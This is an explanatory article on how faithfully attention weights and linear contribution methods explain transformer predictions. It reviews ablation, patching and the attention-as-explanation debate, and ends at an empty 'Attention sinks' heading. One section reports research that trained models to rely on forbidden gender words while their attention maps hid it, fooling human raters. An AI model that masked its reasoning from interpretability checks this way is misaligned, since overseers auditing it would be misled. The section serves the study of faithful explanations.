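# How faithfully linear and rollout approximations explain softmax attention in transformers

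## What softmax attention computes and how an explanation of it is tested

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in a language model, predicts the next token. Attention lets the computation at one position in the sequence use information from other positions. Because the output of attention is a weighted sum, researchers often explain a prediction by how much each token or head added to the sum. But a function called the softmax computes the weights, and they change whenever the input changes. Explanations based on the sum leave out this change, which can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on the model and the prompt.

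### One attention head

The standard formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. At every position the model holds a vector; write $x_j$ for the vector at position $j$. An attention head, the basic unit of an attention layer, multiplies each of these vectors by three learned matrices and so gets a query $q_j$, a key $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ for each position. To compute its output at position $i$, the head takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with the key of each position $j$ and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key vector. The result is the attention score $s_{ij}$. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

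$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(s_{im})}$$

For one query position the weights are positive and sum to 1. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the products and applies a fourth learned matrix, $W_O$:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

The sums stop at position $i$ because a model that predicts the next token must not use tokens it hasn't predicted yet. In practice, the model sets the scores for later positions to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. When people say a head "attends" to a position, they mean the position has a large weight.

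A small example shows how the weights hang together. Take a query position with three keys and scores of 2, 1 and 0. The weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now change the third token so that its score rises to 2 as well, and leave everything else alone. The weights become 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The first position has lost more than a third of its weight although neither its own key nor the query changed. (The ratio between the first two weights is the same as before, since it depends only on the difference between their scores.)

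Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ affects how the weights respond to changes in the scores. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. With the 64-dimensional keys of the original model, unscaled scores would have a standard deviation of 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores of that size push the softmax into regions where its gradient is extremely small. In this condition, called saturation, one weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the scores barely affect it. With scores of 10, 1 and 0, for example, the first weight is 0.9998, and raising the first score to 11 adds about 0.0001. The scaling makes saturation less likely early in training, but a trained head can still learn large scores.

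### From one head to a whole model

An attention layer runs several heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer has eight per layer, and GPT-2 small, an old and small OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use for much of their work, has twelve. In the original description, the layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, so each head in a layer contributes to the sum independently of the others.

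Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector at each position that starts as the token's embedding. After the attention layer comes an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. MLPs and normalisation, the other operation in each layer, work on one position at a time, so attention is the only operation in a standard transformer that moves information between positions. *Sightline* (2026) bases its theory of data flow in language models on this fact. Some newer hybrid models replace some of the attention layers with state-space layers, which also move information between positions.

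Finally, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by an unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A second softmax, separate from the one inside the attention heads, turns the logits into probabilities. Many explanations stop at the logits to avoid this second softmax. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers often work with the difference between two logits.

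Every component contributes to the logits by addition, so the logits can be split into separate terms. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes them as the token's own embedding plus the output of every head and every MLP, each multiplied by the unembedding matrix. In a model without MLPs, the residual stream is strictly a linear combination of the embeddings and the head outputs, according to *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025). The logits are linear in the component outputs but not in the tokens, because computing each head's output involves a softmax.

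Normalisation spoils even the first of these statements a little. Layer normalisation takes a vector $z$, subtracts the mean $\mu(z)$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(z)$, and applies a learned scale and shift:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(z) = \frac{z - \mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

The original transformer normalised after each layer's addition, but modern models normalise the input to each layer and normalise once more before the unembedding. Many use RMSNorm, a variant that doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. In both cases the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a change in one component's output rescales all the others. Ferrando and colleagues note that the operation is linear, up to a constant shift, only if one treats the divisor $\sigma(z)$ as a constant.

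In practice, people often leave out normalisation. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) projects each head's output on the logit and ignores normalisation, on the grounds that the score only compares components of the same residual state. That reasoning holds for comparing heads within a single run, but not for estimating the effect of removing a head, because removal also changes the normalisation divisor.

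### Two routes from the input to the output

The input enters the head formula through the value vectors and the attention weights. If the weights $a_{ij}$ are held fixed, the head's output is linear in the value vectors, so doubling $v_j$ doubles its term and leaves the others unchanged. The weights themselves depend on the input nonlinearly. Each score is a product of two inputs, one on the query side and one on the key side, and the softmax exponentiates that score and divides it by a total that includes a term from every other position.

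Elhage and colleagues treat the two routes separately and justify this with a thought experiment. The model runs once while all its attention weights are recorded, then runs again with the recorded weights in place of the ones it would compute. In the attention-only models they study, with normalisation set aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Most linear explanations of attention use some form of this technique, known as fixed or frozen attention weights. It doesn't make a full model linear, because the MLPs are also nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues also describe a limit of this technique. When a later head moves on information that an earlier head moved, the pair acts like a single head, but no such reduction is available when the earlier head changes the later head's attention *weights*.

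One example is the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which a model has to complete a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, here "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this task in GPT-2 small and scored the model by the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

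Both routes matter in this task. A group of late heads, the Name Movers, use the value route: they attend to the right name with an average weight of 0.59 and copy it to the output. Four heads in earlier layers, the S-Inhibition heads, attend mostly to the second "John" and write into the *queries* of the Name Movers. When Wang and colleagues replaced this signal with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names, the Name Movers put more weight on the first "John" and less on "Mary", and the logit difference dropped. The S-Inhibition heads are not among the few heads with a large direct effect on the logits, and an explanation that froze the attention weights would miss their influence on the Name Movers.

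### Contribution, effect and faithfulness

A *contribution* is the term that a token, head or feature adds to a sum when everything else, including the attention weights, stays fixed. In a single head, the contribution of token position $j$ is $a_{ij} v_j W_O$, and multiplying that by a word's unembedding vector gives the contribution in logits. Applying the same multiplication to the head's full output is called direct logit attribution.

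An *effect* is the change in the model's output when someone removes or alters the token, head or feature and recomputes the rest of the model. Removing token $j$ removes its term from the head's sum, and the contribution measures only that term. But the remaining weights also grow, because they must still sum to 1. The vectors at later positions change too, because earlier layers had copied information from $j$ into them, and this changes the queries and keys of later layers. The contribution is accurate for the run that produced it, but it may not predict the result of another run. Even within one head, the contribution and the effect can differ considerably.

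*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation agrees with what the model computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the paper's invented example, a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because the nonsensical highlights would warn them off wrong answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model would not need the explanation. Attention weights are easy to mistake for an explanation because a heat map that highlights sensible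 words looks like one.

They also argue against a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so somebody will always find an input on which it fails, and it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, tie the idea to experiment: a faithful explanation correctly predicts how interventions change the model's behaviour. (Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" for something narrower, namely how close a selected set of heads comes to the whole model's score when the other heads are knocked out. Their set for IOI reached 87%. The two senses are easy to confuse.)

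Heat maps over tokens also assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of one another, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg state without endorsing. The three-key example violates it even within a single head, because the third token changed how much the first one counted. Since the assumption is false in general, the useful empirical question is when contributions computed from a sum predict effects.

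### The basic tests

All of the usual tests compare an explanation with the result of some intervention. They differ in what the experimenter changes.

Leave-one-out (LOO) measures each input token's effect by removing only that token, rerunning the model and recording how far the probability or logit of the original prediction falls. A prompt of $n$ tokens takes $n$ extra runs.

Head ablation does the same to a part of the model. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) set the output of one head to zero at test time and measured the change in performance. Only 8 of the 96 encoder self-attention heads in an English–French translation model made a statistically significant difference when removed, and 4 of those 8 removals improved the translations. Zero is an arbitrary replacement, and later layers may depend on a head's average output. Wang and colleagues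 got noisy results with zero ablation and switched to mean ablation, which replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts.

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher might save the output of one MLP layer on the Louvre prompt, paste it into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and measure how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark rather than English grammar. Pasting activations from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether they are enough to restore the behaviour, while pasting corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether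 the behaviour needs the clean ones. Researchers often report the result as a fraction, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does for prompts about counting letters. The share of the lost performance that a clean activation restores is $(p - r)/(c - r)$, where $c$ is the model's performance on the clean prompt, $r$ is its performance on the corrupted prompt, and $p$ is its performance on the corrupted prompt with the clean activation pasted in. A value of 0 means the patch restored none of the lost performance, and 1 means it restored all of it.

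A deletion test removes tokens in the order the explanation ranks them, highest first, and tracks the model's output. If the ranking is good, the prediction should deteriorate sharply after the first few removals. Two common scores use the same idea. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency measures how well the prediction is preserved when only those tokens are kept.

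The last kind of test correlates the explanation's scores with ablation scores. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) compared attention weights with leave-one-out scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is based on how often the two lists put a pair of tokens in the same order. Pearson correlation also uses the sizes of the scores, so one or two very influential tokens can dominate it. Neither measure detects errors of scale. If every contribution were exactly twice the measured effect, the correlation would be perfect, but using the contributions to predict how a deletion changes the logit would give answers that are wrong by a factor of two.

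## Raw attention weights as explanations

The simplest way to explain an attention model is to show its attention weights and read a high weight as a sign that the token mattered. People did this well before transformers became dominant. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) quotes a study of gender bias in models that guess a person's occupation from a biography. Its researchers looked at the weights on words like "she" and "he" and wrote that "the attention weights indicate which tokens are most predictive". Some transformer heads have clear patterns that encourage the same reading. Kadem and Zheng mention heads that link verbs to their objects, such as "baked" to "cake".

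Using raw attention weights as explanations keeps the weight $a_{ij}$ from the head formula and ignores the value vector, the output matrix and all later layers. Between 2019 and 2022 several groups tested how much this loses, but most of them didn't use transformers. Their typical model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, here in both directions, and produces a vector called a hidden state for each position. A single-head attention layer then weights the hidden states and adds them up, and a classifier turns the sum into a prediction. This setting is favourable for attention weights because only the classifier comes after them. However, each word's hidden state already contains information about its neighbours, because the LSTM has read those too.

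### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace trained such models on movie reviews, news articles, tweets about drug reactions, hospital discharge summaries, question-answering datasets and sentence pairs. For each test text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with rankings by leave-one-out score and by gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input.

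Attention weights ranked tokens only weakly in line with leave-one-out scores and gradients. With the LSTM, the average Kendall correlation between weights and leave-one-out scores ranged from −0.01 on one of the question-answering tasks to 0.47 on discharge summaries of patients with anemia. On IMDb movie reviews it was 0.34. The correlations with gradients were similar, from −0.02 to 0.49. Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 or slightly more on average.

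Much of the disagreement seems to come from the LSTM. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with an encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and leave-one-out scores rose by about 0.375 on average, and the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.50 and 0.79. The rise for gradients is partly due to how Jain and Wallace computed them. They held the attention weights fixed, and if no information passes between words, each word's gradient is then its attention weight times a factor that depends on the word and the classifier. The rise for leave-one-out scores is better evidence because leave-one-out recomputes the weights.

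A correlation of 0.34 may make attention look worse than it is, because Kendall's measure counts every pair of words equally. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and if most of them hardly matter, a heat map could pick out the decisive word and still score badly because it ranked the unimportant ones in the wrong order. There is also no agreed standard to compare with. The 2021 survey *Order in the Court* is subtitled "Explainable AI Methods Prone to Disagreement", and if the methods disagree among themselves, a low correlation with gradients doesn't show which ranking is wrong. The leave-one-out result is harder to dismiss because its scores measure the effect of removing each word. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation experiments convincing, even though their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, disputes much of the original paper.

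### Different weights, same prediction

The dispute was about Jain and Wallace's second experiment, which kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times, and the prediction often hardly changed. They then searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but give almost the same prediction. In one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". A different set of weights highlighted "was", and the model's output was still 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Jain and Wallace concluded that a heat map of the original weights is misleading, because a very different heat map would have gone with the same prediction.

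Different attention weights can produce the same prediction partly because an LSTM spreads information along the text, which makes its hidden states more alike. If the hidden states were identical, any weights that sum to 1 would produce the same sum. A yes-or-no classifier also uses only one number from that sum, and many different weightings of 179 terms give the same number.

Wiegreffe and Pinter made two objections. First, a model computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace had detached that component and picked new weights separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a single trained model could produce those weights. Second, attention offers one possible explanation, so the existence of another doesn't make it false.

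I think there is a further problem with the experiment, at least for the purposes of faithfulness as defined here.

Shuffling the attention weights leaves the tokens unchanged, but someone who reads a heat map usually wants to know what would happen if the tokens changed. A prediction can stay the same after the weights are shuffled and still depend on a word such as "waste", because information about that word may have spread to several hidden states.

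Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their own tests, only on LSTMs and yes-or-no tasks. They first forced the model to give every position the same weight. On two news datasets this lowered F1 (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets, because if a model doesn't need attention, its weights can't explain much. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point. On movie-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), the attention weights stayed much the same across models. On discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they varied a lot from the starting point alone, which makes the adversarial weights there less impressive.

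Next they trained whole adversarial models, rewarding each for matching the original model's predictions while moving its attention weights away from the original ones. This addresses their first objection, because such a model computes its unusual weights itself. Finally, they took the weights from each LSTM and imposed them on a simple network that processes each word in isolation, to test whether the weights identify informative words.

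| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original LSTM | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word network, original LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word network, adversarial LSTM's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

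On IMDb, the adversarial LSTM did as well as the original, although its attention weights were very different (an average divergence of 0.615, where the maximum is about 0.693). So a complete model can make similar predictions with a different heat map. On the diabetes dataset, the same setting reduced accuracy, and the weights could move only about two thirds as far before accuracy fell. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention is easy to manipulate, but considerably less easy than the original experiment suggested.

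The last two rows are their main evidence in favour of attention. The original weights helped the word-by-word network on all four datasets, whereas the adversarial weights made it perform worse than equal weights did on SST and IMDb. This suggests that ordinary training tends to put weight on informative words. The adversarial weights may still accurately describe the adversarial LSTM, because that model may have moved information to the positions it attends to. The word-by-word network couldn't use that information, since its only input at each position is the word itself.

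Kadem and Zheng credit Wiegreffe and Pinter with resolving the debate by separating plausible explanations from faithful ones. This distinction clarifies what the two sides were arguing about, but they disagree less about faithfulness than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter say their results should give pause to anyone who hopes to find the one true, faithful interpretation in attention weights.

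### Removing weights until the decision flips

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed positions instead of rearranging weights. They set the chosen weights to zero, scaled up the others to sum to 1 again, and reran the classifier. This gives the same weights as a softmax computed without the removed positions. In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, removing the first position leaves 0.73 and 0.27. The hidden states are unchanged, so the method tests the inputs to the attention layer rather than the original words, which makes it an easier test to pass than leave-one-out.

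The models sorted Yahoo Answers questions by topic and predicted the ratings of IMDb, Amazon and Yelp reviews, with five or ten classes. Some were "flat", with one attention layer over all the words. Others were hierarchical, with one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences. Serrano and Smith tested only the sentence-level layer in the hierarchical models.

Serrano and Smith first removed the position with the highest weight and, separately, one chosen at random. Removing the highest-weighted position nearly always changed the output more, and in most exceptions the two weights were close. But the changes were often tiny. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, even though these models typically attend over ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and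 Smith suggest that the evidence is often repeated. For example, several sentences of a question may each show that it is about sport.

A deletion test removed attention weights in ranked order until the predicted class flipped. It compared ranking by attention weight with a random order and with ranking by gradient, which measures how strongly the model's decision responds to a small change in each weight. Attention often beat the random order but lost to gradients. For each of the 16 models with an encoder, gradients flipped the decision sooner than attention in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse. Ranking by the gradient multiplied by the weight often worked slightly better than ranking by the gradient alone.

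The decisions also flipped only after many removals, especially in the flat recurrent models, which usually attend over hundreds of words. Any ranking will need many removals if the evidence is spread over the whole text, so the late flips alone don't count against attention. The stronger evidence against it is the comparison with gradients, which shows that removing smaller sets would have flipped the decisions.

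As in Jain and Wallace's experiments, the results depended heavily on the encoder. Decisions flipped sooner when the encoder could combine only neighbouring words, and much sooner with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. So the weights are a better guide when each position still represents its own word.

### Models trained to hide what they use

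Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries moved attention away from wherever it had been. Pruthi and colleagues had a more practical worry, that a company could train a model to use a forbidden feature while its attention weights looked innocent. They chose a set of "impermissible" words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

$$R = -\lambda \log(1 - m)$$

Here $m$ is the total attention weight on the impermissible words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when $m = 0$ and grows without limit as $m$ approaches 1.

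One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, with training data skewed so that gender was a useful clue. An ordinary LSTM got 96.4% right and put 50.3% of its attention on gender words. Training with a penalty on attention to those words reduced that share to 0.08% and left accuracy at 96.4%. A model that never saw the gender words got 93.3%. Removing gender information lowered accuracy more in a task where the label depends only on the pronouns. BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, got 100% right on this task, and 72.8% when the pronouns were anonymised. After training with a penalty on the head that attended to the pronouns most, it got 99.9% right with less than 0.001% of attention on them.

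The trick didn't always work. In a sentiment task where only half of the text was relevant, the LSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61% when the penalty shifted its attention away from that half. BERT lost almost no accuracy on the same task.

Pruthi and colleagues then showed three graduate students heat maps for the occupation task and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students said yes for 66% of the predictions with the ordinary weights and for none with the manipulated ones, though both models relied on gender. They also rated the manipulated heat maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Maps from Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial method scored 1.00, because they tended to put all the weight on a single uninformative word.

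The LSTM can use a word it barely attends to because it passes the word's information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the LSTM still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. A model with no encoder can't pass information between positions, and its accuracy dropped to about 50%. It had learned to make the vectors for the impermissible words much longer, so that even a tiny weight made a difference. Conversely, a large weight on a very short value vector adds little, which is a reason to look at whole contributions and not only at weights. Pruthi and colleagues traced these workarounds in the simpler models, but it is less clear how BERT used the impermissible words.

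These experiments show that attention can be made misleading on purpose, but they don't measure how often this happens by accident. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied classification tasks in which only a small segment of the input determines the answer. They found that ordinary training can also produce accurate models whose attention doesn't reveal that segment. Training methods that encourage sparse attention, with most weights near zero, helped.

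### The missing sign

Even when an attention weight accurately reflects how much a token matters, it can't show whether the token supports or opposes the prediction, because it is never negative. Suppose a model classifies a restaurant review as negative, and the review praises the "good service" but calls the food "horrible garbage". Both phrases may get high weights, and a heat map would colour them the same even though "good service" counts against the prediction.

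Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their test takes the token with the largest score in the explanation, removes it and records the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $x^*$ the removed token. Liu and colleagues count a violation if the explanation gave $x^*$ a positive score but the confidence rose without it, because the explanation then has the direction of the token's effect wrong. They averaged over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, blocking attention to it and replacing it with a mask.

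In models with a single attention mechanism on top of another network, raw attention got the direction of a token's effect wrong in 30.9% of cases, compared with 42.5% for random scores. In VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images, raw attention gave some indication of the size of a token's effect but almost none of its direction. It got the direction wrong in 45.4% of cases, hardly better than the 46.8% for random scores. On tests that ignore direction, it clearly beat random scores, and its rank correlation with the size of the effects was 0.36, against 0.00 for random scores.

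Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives the score a sign and greatly reduced violations, from 31% to 2% on Yelp reviews. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the sign, but their breakdown is more mixed. On AG News, a set of news articles, raw attention had 28% violations. Using only the sign of the gradient reduced this to 18%, while using only its size, which leaves every score positive, reduced it to 7%. On that dataset, choosing a token that matters seems to help at least as much as knowing the direction of its effect.

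The test also counts all violations equally, whether removing the token raises the confidence by a thousandth or by half, so some violations may be little more than noise around zero.

### From recurrent networks to current language models

The exact numbers from the LSTM experiments shouldn't be carried over to transformers. Jain and Wallace got comparable results with the scaled dot-product scores that transformers use, but in a model with one attention layer. Serrano and Smith warn that multi-head attention and self-attention, where every position attends to the others, may behave differently. A transformer also has many heads in many layers, so producing a single heat map requires choosing a head or averaging over them. The residual stream also carries information forward without attention.

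The reasons for the failures carry over to transformers better. Transformers mix information between positions in every layer, so by the later layers a position no longer represents only its own token. Their value vectors differ in length, and their attention weights don't show whether a contribution is positive or negative. Pruthi and colleagues' experiments with BERT and Liu and colleagues' experiments with models that answer questions about images provide direct evidence that transformers can fail in these ways. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites work arguing that the usefulness of attention as an explanation varies heavily with the task.

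*Order in the Court* (2021) notes that some researchers asked as early as 2020 why explanations should rely on attention weights when other methods already existed for measuring the importance of input tokens. Kadem and Zheng (2026) still find attention visualizations useful for suggesting hypotheses, which then need to be tested by intervention.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates the problem by comparing cases where a language model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it used the word anyway. On prompts that pushed strongly towards the forbidden word, the average attention to that word in the instruction at the point of decision was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The average attention to the words "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages were too similar to predict whether the model would obey.

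But these are averages over heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few important heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. If one of them moved a tenth of its attention from one word to another, the average over all 144 would change by less than 0.001.

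## Fixed attention weights in a single layer

A heat map of attention weights omits the value vectors, which carry the information a head takes from each position. Several methods proposed since 2019 include them by examining the whole term that each position adds to the head's output, and the better ones track the model's behaviour more closely than raw weights do. But these methods hold the weights fixed at their values from the original run, so they can rank tokens in the wrong order even within a single head.

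### Zeroing a value and masking a token

Take one head at one query position, and let $v_j$ stand for the value vector of position $j$ after multiplication by the output matrix. The head's output is

$$o = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

Setting $v_j$ to zero while keeping the weights fixed removes exactly its contribution, $a_j v_j$, from the output. The sum covers only the value route, which Elhage and colleagues call the OV (output-value) circuit, and not the QK (query-key) circuit, which computes the weights. It therefore doesn't show where the weight on position $j$ would go if the head couldn't attend to $j$.

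That question has an exact answer. Masking token $j$ means setting its score to minus infinity. As in Serrano and Smith's removals, its weight becomes zero and the others grow to fill the gap, each by a factor of $1/(1-a_j)$. Write $o_{-j}$ for the new output:

$$\begin{aligned}
o_{-j} &= \sum_{m \neq j} \frac{a_m}{1-a_j}\, v_m \\
&= \frac{o - a_j v_j}{1-a_j} \\
o - o_{-j} &= \frac{a_j\,(v_j - o)}{1-a_j}
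\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the effect of masking. An example with three tokens whose values are single numbers shows how much this effect can differ from the contribution. The output is $1.0 + 0.6 - 0.2 = 1.4$.

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution | Output when masked | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.14 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 | 2.0 | −0.6 |

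The third token ranks as least important by contribution but ties with the first token for most important by masking, because removing the third token raises the output by as much as removing the first lowers it.

The effect of masking token $j$ equals $a_j(v_j - o_{-j})$, where $o_{-j}$ is the head's output without that token. The effect therefore depends on how far the token's value is from that output, whereas the token's contribution, $a_j v_j$, depends on how far its value is from zero. The third token's value is close to zero but far from 2, the value of both other tokens, so masking it changes the output by more than the size of its contribution.

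Zero is also a fairly arbitrary point of comparison. If you add 1 to all three values, the output rises by 1 and the effects of masking stay the same, but the contributions become 1.5, 0.9 and 0. Many real models similarly add a learned constant (a bias) to every value vector. Because the weights sum to 1, the bias passes unchanged to the output, and the size of each token's contribution depends on whether you count the bias as part of it.

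The masking formula has recently become useful to engineers. A language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a memory called the KV cache, and on long texts engineers save space by evicting some of the entries, which masks those tokens for every later query. *CAOTE* (2025) noted that eviction methods mostly chose tokens by attention scores, and proposed to choose them by the change in the head's output. *PeekKV* (2026) and *DropKV* (2026) both prove the formula for one token, and *DropKV* proves it for sets of tokens as well. *MomentKV* (2026) splits the error from evicting a set $J$ into a size and a direction. In the notation used here:

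$$o - o_{-J} = P_J\,(\bar v_J - o_{-J})$$

where $P_J$ is the total weight of the evicted tokens and $\bar v_J$ is the weighted average of their values. In the example, masking the first two tokens together lowers the output by $0.8 \times (2 - (-1)) = 2.4$, although their separate effects come to only 0.86. When only one of the two is missing, the other picks up most of its weight and supplies the same value. Contributions always add up, but here they add up to 1.6, which is also wrong.

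All of this is exact only for one head whose other queries, keys and values stay the same. Deleting a word from the prompt generally changes at least some of them.

### The size of a contribution

In a real model each contribution is a vector, with 768 entries in BERT-base, but a heat map needs one number per token. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed using the vector's length (norm), $\lVert a_j v_j \rVert$. A token with a large weight but a tiny value vector then scores low, which is correct if the score is meant to measure how much the token added to the output.

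"Attention is Not Only a Weight" tested BERT-base on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens per sequence. Within a head, the lengths of the value vectors typically varied by about 22% around their mean, so for most tokens the norm of the weighted vector roughly tracks the attention weight. The exceptions are the tokens with the largest weights. Many heads give a lot of attention to the special separator token that follows each paragraph in BERT's input. For separators, the rank correlation between attention weight and value length was −0.69, so separators that got more attention tended to have shorter value vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for the special token that opens the sequence, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

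Common words generally had short value vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its value vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT seems to reduce the influence of uninformative words mostly by giving them short value vectors, which a map of the attention weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested norms on a German–English translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest weight or the largest contribution, and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. When the English word was the one the model had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with contributions, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a word-alignment program. The error rates rose to 47.7% and 41.4% for the word the model was about to produce. Norms gave lower error rates than weights in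 both cases, but the reference alignment reflects which word pairs people consider correct, so the result supports the plausibility of the method more than its faithfulness.

A vector's length also ignores its direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out in the sum, but both still look important by length. The ALTI method (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) therefore measures how far each contribution lies from the block's full output. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) cites that work as evidence that the ordinary Euclidean norm is unreliable here. Norms don't help with masking either. In the three-token example they are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, so the third token still ranks last.

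A head's output is only part of what a layer passes on. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) extended the sum to the whole attention block, which includes all the heads, the residual connection, which adds back the position's old vector, and the layer normalisation that follows. The terms add up exactly to the block's output, apart from a constant, because the method holds the normalisation divisor fixed along with the attention weights.

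The same study then measured how much of a position's new vector comes from other positions rather than from the position itself. In BERT-base, the share from other positions is 97.1% when measured by attention weights and 85.2% when measured by the norms of the contributions. Including the residual connection lowers it to 22.3%, and including normalisation as well lowers it to 18.8%. Earlier work had assumed that attention and the residual connection count equally, which gives 48.6%. In RoBERTa-base, a similar model, the share was 16.2% with everything included. It was larger in shallow models (37% in BERT-tiny, against 15% in BERT-large).

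A low share could help to explain why researchers can often remove heads without much damage. It is less clear that a low share means the layer depends little on context. As Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) object in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, the residual connection carries a vector that already contains information from other words, added by earlier layers, and the ratio counts all of it as the position's own. A small contribution from context can also change the model's prediction. If a verb in a sentence is hidden, a slight change to the vector at that position might be enough to determine whether the model predicts a singular or plural verb.

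### Attention sinks

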